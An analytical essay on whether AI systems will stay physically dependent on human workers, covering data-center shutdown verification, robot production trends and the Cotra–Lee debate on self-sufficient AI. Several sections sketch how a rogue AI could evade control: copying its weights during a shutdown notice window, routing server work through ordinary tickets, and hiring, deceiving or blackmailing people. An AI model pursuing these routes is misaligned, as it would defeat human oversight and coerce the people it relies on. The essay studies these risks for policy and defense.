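*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which covers how countries could prove to one another that they had stopped a training run, defines unplugging a data center as cutting both its main and backup power. Inspectors who knew what generators the site had could check a shutdown from outside by measuring its power draw, and possibly with thermal cameras. Unplugging the whole site would also stop any important computing unrelated to AI, which is a reason to keep the two at separate sites. Operators could instead unplug only the AI servers, but inspectors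 would then probably need cameras or visits to check.

Advance warning also weakens physical control. The Texas regulator has ordered a data center run by the developer Crusoe, which has a shared power arrangement with a wind farm, to disconnect completely when ERCOT instructs it to in a transmission emergency. According to the law firm White & Case, ERCOT must give at least 60 minutes' notice when practicable. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it elsewhere over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is slow for a data center, would take about 13 minutes. An AI system that could read the operator's messages and reach its own files would have plenty of time to copy itself, though the copy would still need somewhere to run. An emergency order aimed at AI would therefore have to come without notice.

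A remote switch also relies on networked software, so a skilled attacker might disable it. In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton against the emergency shutdown controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. A hand-operated breaker is safer in this respect, but someone has to know when to open it.

### Orders without explanations

Most technicians wouldn't know who ordered a job, because they work from tickets, and a ticket for a replacement server looks the same whoever ordered it. So does the Equinix installation form.

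A reader of Lee's newsletter gave a similar example from an Amazon warehouse, where workers take items off shelves and pack them as the software directs. An AI system that controlled the software could ship anything without their noticing. The reader also imagined fake phone calls that persuaded people to assemble swarms of toy drones, and Lee answered that he had trouble seeing how this led to taking over the world. But an AI system whose only goal is to stay in operation just needs a working server, and completing the ticket ordinarily provides one.

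Meta may be moving further in this direction. *Meta is Looking to Replace Data Centre Workers with Robots* (iPhone in Canada, 2026) reports that the company is developing AI tools to guide lower-skilled workers through complex tasks. Staff worry that Meta will stop hiring experienced troubleshooters in favor of lower-paid "smart hands", who carry out an AI agent's instructions in real time when a robot gets stuck. *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (Sheera, 2026) quotes one worker who described smart hands as "just capable enough to follow AI instructions and not mess anything up."

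If the staff are right, technicians will lose leverage. A company can train someone to follow instructions much faster than it can train a troubleshooter, so it could easily replace anyone who refused. The new workers would also understand less of what they were doing. A troubleshooter working out why a server failed might notice that it was running a job nobody had scheduled, but a worker told to "swap the third tray from the top" probably wouldn't.

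These accounts come from employees who fear for their jobs, and Meta says it needs more workers. But a larger workforce has no more leverage if each worker is easy to replace. The tools could also help people keep watch by recording every instruction, and Meta could have them show the technician the name of whoever approved the job. The approval would have to come through a separate system, because an AI system that controlled the tickets could enter any name.

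### Hiring, deceiving and threatening people

An AI system could also approach people directly. Another reader of Lee's newsletter suggested that the system could earn money from remote jobs and pay people to act for it, or break into someone's email and blackmail them.

Lee thinks an AI system that hired a large workforce would be discovered. He imagined one trying to build an army with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers. It would need large factories, which require permits almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Recruits skilled enough to build killer robots would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. On a deserted island, the AI system would need ports and airports before it could build the factories, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries.

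Lee's example works because weapons look suspicious, but computers don't. Fortune's *Inside Meta's chaotic AI boomtown in rural Louisiana* (2026) describes Meta's Hyperion site as five miles long, with trucks streaming in before sunrise. The thousands of people who work there have no reason to call the police. An AI system seeking more computing power could have people build it in full view, as long as an ordinary company appeared to be the customer.

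*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes publicity campaigns that ask people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems. A campaign might deter someone about to take a bribe. It would do less for people who didn't realize the warning applied to them, and a blackmail victim may need protection more than persuasion. These defenses would all work better against an AI system that needed many helpers than against one that needed a few.

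### How many people it would need

Nobody has counted the people needed to keep AI systems running. Cotra asks how many people could die today without affecting these systems, and she wants researchers to map every job in the chain and track the total as it shrinks. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Lee gave the same range for a future society in which AI systems made the decisions and people did the physical work.

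The number of people a hostile AI system would need matters partly because secrets are hard to keep in large groups. Suppose each person who knowingly helps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it. With 100 helpers, there is a 90% chance that nobody does (0.999^100). With 1,000 helpers the chance falls to 37%, and with 10,000 it is about 1 in 22,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented and real people influence one another, but a conspiracy of tens of thousands would clearly be harder to keep secret than one of hundreds.

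An AI system that needed fewer people could also choose its helpers more freely. If it needed only 1,000, it could look among billions for the most loyal, desperate or easily frightened. If it needed tens of millions, including specialists at particular chip factories, it would mostly have to work with whoever held those jobs.

Cotra describes a possible halfway stage in which an AI population depends on about 1,000 people doing unskilled physical work. The workers would wear head cameras and take instructions from an AI system through earpieces, while millions of robots did the rest. Meta's reported tools for guiding technicians would be a small step toward this.

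Lee agrees that AI systems could direct people this way long before robots could do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. He also thinks 1,000 is far too few, because the jobs left over from automation would be scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needed a person for 1% of its work, that person would have to be in Chile. After adding logging, telephone poles and cables in crawl spaces, he expects the total to be at least in the millions.

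That reasoning is convincing for an AI system trying to keep modern industry going, but less so for one with smaller needs. A single copy of a model like DeepSeek V3 can run on one server with eight recent GPUs, though Huawei's researchers spread theirs over 80 chips. A handful of technicians might be enough to keep it running for a few months, provided everyone else kept the grid running as usual.

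Most of the tens of millions of people whose work an AI system depends on would carry on as usual. Gas pipeline workers, for example, help power AI data centers whether or not they think about it, and they could stop only by cutting off everyone else on the pipeline too. Far fewer people could realistically refuse than the system depends on, and it has to win over or replace only those who would otherwise stop.

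Governments could try to keep the number of people needed for maintenance high. One of Lee's readers proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another preferred to allow repair robots but have them take commands only from an on-site operator, who might control up to ten of them. The first reader replied that inspectors could check a robot's dexterity more easily than they could find a hidden wireless connection. Either rule would have to apply worldwide and would give up some of the savings from using robots.

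### Power over the people it needs

In her essay on self-sufficient AI, Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could effectively take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. They might also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed, perhaps in secret. She therefore warns against waiting for a self-sufficient AI population before taking safety measures.

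An AI system might not need to force people to give it control. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is trying to persuade the world to stop making AI systems more powerful, describes people handing over control because it is profitable. In one example, two investment firms use equally good trading AIs, but one has a team that checks every recommendation and the other acts on them without checking. Once such AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm makes much more money because it can trade far more often. If the same thing happens in other industries, the most capable AI system ends up running much of the economy.

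Refusing to cooperate with the AI would then mean giving up its benefits. If a hospital had used AI to go from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200, stopping would mean losing 100 more patients a week. Data center operators have a commercial reason to cooperate, because they lose money on every server they leave broken and competitors would take their customers.

The essay also describes how, after Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. By MIRI's figures, the 2003 blackout in New York killed as many as 90 people and the Texas grid failure of 2021 killed about 700. Anyone proposing a shutdown on that scale would have to convince the public of a threat that many people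 did not believe in.

Shutting down a few AI data centers would do far less harm than blacking out a country, and operators do switch off computers when they see a good enough reason. When the cooling failed in Sydney, Microsoft's staff shut down two data halls to protect the company's own equipment. But a company has a weaker motive to shut down a profitable AI system when the danger is mainly to other people, which is the usual argument for letting a government order a shutdown.

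### Stopping repairs, cutting power and refusing to build

People could withhold their help by stopping repairs, cutting the power or refusing to build new sites. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the idea of a simple off switch assumes that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop it without causing something worse.

| | Stopping repairs | Cutting power | Refusing to build |
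|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Servers fail over months or years | A site stops at once, unless it has backup power | Growth slows after a delay of years |
| Knowledge | Which machines the AI system uses | Every place where it runs | Which projects would add to its capacity |
| Authority | Technicians can refuse, but employers can replace them | Site owners, grid operators, governments | Owners, local officials, utilities, governments |
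| Coordination | Everyone able to do the repairs, for as long as it takes | A few people per site, at every site at once | Builders and governments in competing countries |

Stopping repairs is the weakest option on its own, because a site could take nearly three years to lose half its servers. The AI system would have that time to find other workers. The owner's losses would grow at the same pace as the pressure on the AI system, so the refusal would have little effect in the early months, when the owner could most easily afford it.

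Workers have more leverage if they refuse to help after a power cut. In the Sydney outage, according to Microsoft, only three people on the night shift could restart the chillers by hand. If a government cut a site's power and those three refused to restart it, the site might stay down until someone else with the right skills arrived. Three people can agree to refuse more easily than 500 can, but they are also easier to bribe or threaten.

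Cutting the power is fast enough to matter in a crisis, as long as people know where to cut. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the exercise, correctly identifying who or what was behind the attack was key to shaping an international response.

Officials would then have to find the hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutdown as fairly straightforward if an AI system runs only in data centers, and much harder if it has spread to personal computers. Even in data centers, the shutdown would have to reach nearly every copy. If an AI system had copies at 20 sites, and each site had an independent 95% chance of being shut down in time, the chance of stopping every copy would be only 36% (0.95^20). A shutdown also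 would not stop what the AI system had already set in motion, such as orders that suppliers were still filling.

Governments could settle the question of authority in advance, but they mostly haven't. According to MIRI's essay, it isn't clear what would happen if a US president ordered every AI lab to shut down tomorrow. The Texas law covers grid emergencies, so it might not apply to a dangerous AI system that drew a steady load harmless to the grid.

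Refusing to build requires the least investigation, because new sites are visible from space and local officials already decide on permits. Construction workers have less power to refuse than one might expect from their numbers, because some of them could be replaced quickly. Hale (2026), in *Meta wants to train Americans to build its data centers*, reports that Meta is putting $115 million into a program that includes a free five-week course. Electricians would be much harder to replace because their apprenticeships are long.

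Countries would have to refuse new data centers together, or companies would build wherever they still could. Even if nobody started a new project today, those already under way could keep adding capacity until about the end of 2029, at Hyperion's pace of about three years from clearing the site to opening. Refusing to build would not affect the GPUs already in service, which is where a dangerous AI system would be running.

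## How long the dependence may last

By refusing to build or repair data centers, people have leverage only as long as machines cannot do the same work. Estimates of how long that will be differ by decades, mostly because of a few disagreements about robots, chip factories and the odd jobs that automation leaves to people.

### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Cotra's January 2026 definition of self-sufficient AI requires that the systems be able to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human has died.

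Just to survive, the AI systems would have to operate robots that maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them. To grow, they could at first shrink their own code to fit more copies on the same hardware. Once they could shrink it no further, they would need new chips, which would require mining high-purity quartz, making wafers and building factories. They would also have to find new materials as old ones ran short, and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry.

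The definition depends on what companies have installed as well as on what AI systems can do. An AI system might be able to run a power plant, but if people still did the work and the site had no robots, it could not keep the plant running after those people died. Cotra thinks this feature of the definition is useful because she expects companies to automate AI production as soon as they can. She also expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody knows whether those people are replaceable.

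Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee's median is 50 years. In his debate with Cotra, he says 20 years is the earliest date that sounds plausible to him and puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds on the path to automation. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines alone can produce something, however little. Farming falls short of this, because machines do far more than they did a thousand years ago but output would still fall to zero if people stopped working. A sector reaches *parity* when removing the AI systems would slow it down more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders a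 computer.

Suppose a factory using both people and AI makes 100 parts a day. If it could make one part a day without people, it would be adequate. If it could make 40 without people but only 30 without AI, it would be past parity. If it could make 105 without people, it would have reached supremacy.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chips, factories, power plants and everything else that AI systems run on. Adequacy in production falls slightly short of self-sufficiency. Factories that made a few GPUs a year without people would be adequate, but the AI population would shrink unless the factories replaced GPUs as fast as they wore out.

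*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a spring 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives Cotra's median dates for parity as early 2030 for research and mid-2032 for production. The post's own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, although its production milestone also requires AI systems to be able to win wars.

Cotra's dates are not fully consistent. A sector cannot reach parity before adequacy, so AI production would probably be able to run without people at some level by mid-2032. Yet in the debate with Lee she gives self-sufficiency within ten years a 50% chance, which implies a median around 2036. The requirement to keep growing indefinitely might explain some of the difference.

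The gap between the median dates for two events also tends to overstate the wait between them. Each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these possible delays add up, which pushes the later median further out. For a different pair of milestones, the Redwood post gives medians three and a half years apart but an expected wait of only about 1.75 years once the first has happened.

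### Why research could come first

Cotra thinks AI research was already close to adequacy when she wrote. She expects parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. Much of AI research is done on computers, so a company that improves an AI system can deploy the new version everywhere at once.

Research also has more tasks that a machine can check than hardware repair does. The Redwood post describes AI agents that write their own tests for software and keep revising it until it passes. On two large software projects, they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. The agents often made poor decisions but could recover from them, whereas a robot that bends a connector can't restore an earlier version of it.

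Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he thought everything needed to automate the engineering side of AI development was in place. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, moved his median forecast for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Cotra expects progress in research to carry over into production. AI systems that had overtaken human researchers would learn new skills, including mining, electrical work and chipmaking, from far less data. The main remaining tasks would be building enough robots and putting AI systems in enough places.

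Lee thinks the remaining part is the slow one. Six years before the debate, he reported on Starship, whose four-mile-an-hour robots delivered lunch on a university campus. They worked well and seemed likely to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects the reasons are poor reliability, maintenance labor and thin profits.

### Hands or control software

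Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Lee attributes much of this to their bodies. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and moves precisely in many directions, and picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors to record what people feel through touch, so there is no good data to train them on.

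Cotra suspects that the control software is the bigger problem. If so, a better AI system could quickly make existing robots useful. Collier mentioned a similar reply to Brooks. Self-driving cars make up for cameras that are worse than eyes by adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and robots might similarly make up for poor touch. Denain and Rivière (2026) note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, that the company Physical Intelligence has achieved high-precision tasks with only simple grippers.

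Teleoperation can test whether a robot is limited by its body or its software. If a skilled person can do a job by controlling the robot remotely, its body is good enough and the limit is its software. The fiber-cleaning experiment at Analog Devices gives Lee some support, because its gripper was too clumsy to work among cables. But Microsoft built a slimmer gripper for much the same job, so at least in a data center, the gripper problem looks like one ordinary engineering can solve.

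### Robots that break

Lee also complains that the hardware doesn't last. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Nobody would buy a robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor.

The argument that the dependence will be short is mostly about price. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* points out that a humanoid robot uses roughly the same kinds of parts as a car. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized model for around $13,500. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would cover its cost in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

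That result depends heavily on reliability. A full week of such work is worth $5,040, so a robot that needed a $5,000 repair every week would save almost nothing. Even with no repairs, a robot that worked at half a person's speed for half the day would take nearly six months to pay for itself.

Robots that fail commercially might still be enough for AI systems to survive, though. Lee himself says that if AI systems needed only a thousand bodies, they could make do with robots that broke down every week by constantly repairing or replacing them. The robots' unreliability protects people mostly because it keeps companies from building many of them.

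### Tens of thousands of humanoids

Companies are building many more humanoid robots. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000. There are three competing counts for the first half of 2026. The market research firm IDC put shipments at nearly 25,000 (IT之家, *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台*, 2026), and Counterpoint Research reported a rise of nearly 300 percent from a year earlier (*Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). The third count is in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Counterpoint's newest total is more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台*, 2026).

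| Period | Humanoids shipped | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Over 13,000 | Omdia, cited by Fortune |
| January–June 2026 | About 19,100 | TechNode |
| January–June 2026 | Over 22,000 | Counterpoint Research |
| January–June 2026 | Nearly 25,000 | IDC, cited by IT之家 |
| January–September 2026 | Over 38,000 | Counterpoint, cited by DIGITIMES |

Few of these robots do the kind of work that keeps AI systems running. Counterpoint found that performances, research and the collection of training data still accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%, or about 4,000 robots combined. IDC's figures show the share for research, shows and government data-collection centers falling from 83.8% of shipments in 2025 to 69%. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures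 unless it counts uses such as rented dancing robots as commercial.

The average price per robot has also fallen, to roughly $30,000 in the first half of 2026 based on IDC's figures. That is about a fifth less than a year earlier, though smaller models may account for some of the drop.

Analysts have kept raising their forecasts for humanoid robot shipments. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 projection for China from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026). In April, IDC (2026) expected 510,000 shipments worldwide in 2030, and by September it expected more than 750,000.

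Counterpoint projects just over 50,000 for 2026, so reaching 750,000 in 2030 means doubling about once a year. If that pace continued, companies would have built 100 million humanoids by about the start of 2037. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to somewhere between 100 million and a billion robots. The two timetables are close, and Cotra and Lee mainly disagree about whether today's robots are good enough for Lee's 10 to 20 years to have begun.

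### How fast factories could respond

Denain and Rivière estimated how many humanoid robots could be produced if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, making demand almost unlimited. They assumed this happened at the end of 2027 and that ordinary managers and workers ran the factories. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

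New factories would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, including about six of a type called planetary. The world makes roughly 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. More dexterous hands, which Lee thinks are necessary, would make the shortage worse and could slow production. Tesla's current design has about 50 motorized joints in each hand, and if much of the industry copied it, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

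Kokotajlo expects a much faster expansion once AI systems are far more capable than people. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (Rodriguez, 2025), he describes an AI company buying car factories and converting them to make robots. He thinks an economy managed by such systems could change about five times faster than the United States did when it mobilized for the Second World War. Denain and Rivière note that the country then took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. At five times that speed, it would have taken about ten months, slightly longer than it takes to build one factory in China today.

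Kokotajlo and researchers at Forethought expect human workers to do much of the early building, with AI systems coaching unskilled people through each task by phone. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would then take over, at first copying themselves about once a year. If this is right, AI systems would use many more human workers shortly before they stopped needing them.

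### Skills that nobody has written down

Lee doubts that anyone could quickly recover the chip industry's unwritten knowledge without its engineers. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems in those skills and thinks the systems will also get much better at working things out by trial and error.

They also disagree about whether companies will have enough incentive to automate. Lee doubts that automating the remaining jobs in a chip factory would be hugely profitable. It would save some salaries, but machines probably already do the routine work, and the people are there because equipment breaks. Cotra thinks the main gain would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and a shortage of trained staff makes it harder to build factories elsewhere. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he isn't sure whether the obstacle is physical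 labor or expertise that is hard to transfer.

Collier raised the harder case of the thousands of suppliers further up the chain, where training an AI system on one obscure process may bring little profit. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those processes.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organizations. That could take time, because someone has to collect the experience and customers may not want to be test subjects. Chipmaking is an extreme example. A wafer takes about three months to get through the factory, so an AI system that learned from finished chips would get about four rounds of feedback a year. It could test many variations in each round and measure wafers along the way, but greater intelligence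 would not make the wafers move much faster.

### The last 1% of the work

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. Often a simple robot bolted to the floor does most of the work and someone carries parts to it, which is cheaper than buying a humanoid that can walk over and fetch them. He also points to Waymo, whose driving software handled 99% of cases about ten years ago, when it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

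People could keep those jobs even after robots can do them, because replacing the last few workers could cost more than it saves. Suppose automation cuts a plant's workforce from 1,000 to 10, and each remaining worker costs $150,000 a year. A $100 million project to replace those ten would take about 67 years to pay for itself, unless the company could sell the technology to many other plants.

Cotra thinks machines will take over the remaining human tasks at about the same time. Software mastered arithmetic and chess one at a time, but language models learned coding, essay writing and conversation together because companies trained them on a very broad mix of tasks. She expects general-purpose robots to follow a similar path.

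An economy of AI systems would also have fewer hard-to-automate tasks than ours. It would need no farms, hospitals or clothing factories, and it could tolerate waste that would bankrupt a company. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, perhaps with bigger knobs. His argument is therefore stronger as a forecast of what companies will do than as a limit on what AI systems could do if they had to.

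### Something other than robots

AI systems might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine very capable AI systems directing people and robots in laboratory work that produces tiny, self-copying, partly biological machines. Living things show that self-copying growth is physically possible, and Kokotajlo points out that grass doubles every few weeks on sunlight and a little water.

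Lee doesn't rule out tiny self-copying machines, but he thinks they might need a new approach that takes decades to develop. He compares the problem to building a real bird. Airplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to make a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. *The Industrial Explosion* puts nanotechnology last, after robot factories, while Cotra thinks biologically inspired machines might come first. Her most basic disagreement with Lee here is over how quickly systems much smarter than people could invent radically new technology. Data on robots provides almost no evidence about this, which makes it the least predictable part of either forecast.

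### Keeping people necessary on purpose

Governments or unions could try to preserve the dependence. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. She argues that AI companies like new technology, face fewer rules than firms that sell to consumers, and could buy suppliers that were slow to automate. This argument seems more convincing for chip design than for power lines and nuclear plants, where licensing rules and unions already shape who does the work. The Redwood forecasts allow for ordinary regulation but mostly leave out aggressive attempts to slow AI, and the post concedes that this may be a mistake.

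Requiring data centers to keep people on site would be cheap. If each of the roughly 1,000 operating jobs expected at Hyperion cost $150,000 a year, the total would be $150 million a year, less than 0.3% of the more than $50 billion that Meta has committed to the project. A union could win a similar rule at a single company through its contract.

Such a rule would preserve jobs but not much of a chokepoint. If capable robots were available, an AI system that had escaped human control could break the staffing law. To keep AI systems physically dependent on people, governments would have to limit the number of robots or, as one of Lee's readers proposed, their capabilities. That would mean giving up cheaper construction, mining and manufacturing as well as cheaper data centers.

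A country that did this alone would also fall behind the others. Davidson and MacAskill suggest in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that authoritarian states may have an advantage in automating industry and could win that race even after losing the one to build the most capable AI. By TechNode's count, Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, so limits adopted only in the West would leave nearly all of today's production untouched. Kokotajlo expects enormous military and economic pressure to build a robot economy first, and wants governments to negotiate international agreements that they can verify by tracking AI chips. Inspectors could also track robot factories, which are much harder to hide than software.

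Even a successful limit would only delay the end of the dependence. If governments lifted it or a country broke it, the first new factories could open in under a year, but building robots by the million would take several more years. A limit on the number of robots would therefore cause a longer delay than a limit on their software, because a company can distribute new software overnight.

### What would change their minds

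Cotra and Lee named several things they would watch over the next two or three years.

| Measurement | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Number of humanoids | Wants to see the production trend | Rapid growth, even of mediocre robots, would be a sign that he is wrong |
| Hands | Wants a graph of improvement, and to know whether $100 million could buy a great hand | Would accept worse hands if robots were cheap and reliable |
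| Control software | No progress in general-purpose robotics would push her forecast later | Watches what the robots can do |
| Cost and repairs | Did not name this | Faster improvement than he expects would bring his forecast forward |
| Automation of chip factories and power plants | Should rise within a few years if she is right | Expects specialized robots to do more, with people still doing the last 1% |

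Cotra and Lee would interpret some of the same evidence differently. If specialized robots took over much of the cabling in data centers while few companies bought humanoids, Cotra would see automation moving up the chain as she predicted. Lee would take the low demand for humanoids as a sign that people were still essential, because he treats humanoids as the early warning that machines can replace a whole worker.

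The evidence since early 2026 favors Cotra on the number of robots, since shipments have exceeded the forecasts. It favors Cotra less on usefulness, because Denain and Rivière find that most humanoids still can't do much useful work and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Shipment figures also don't measure how many hours a robot works before it breaks. Lee's forecast depends heavily on that number, which the factories that bought the 2026 models will be among the first to learn.
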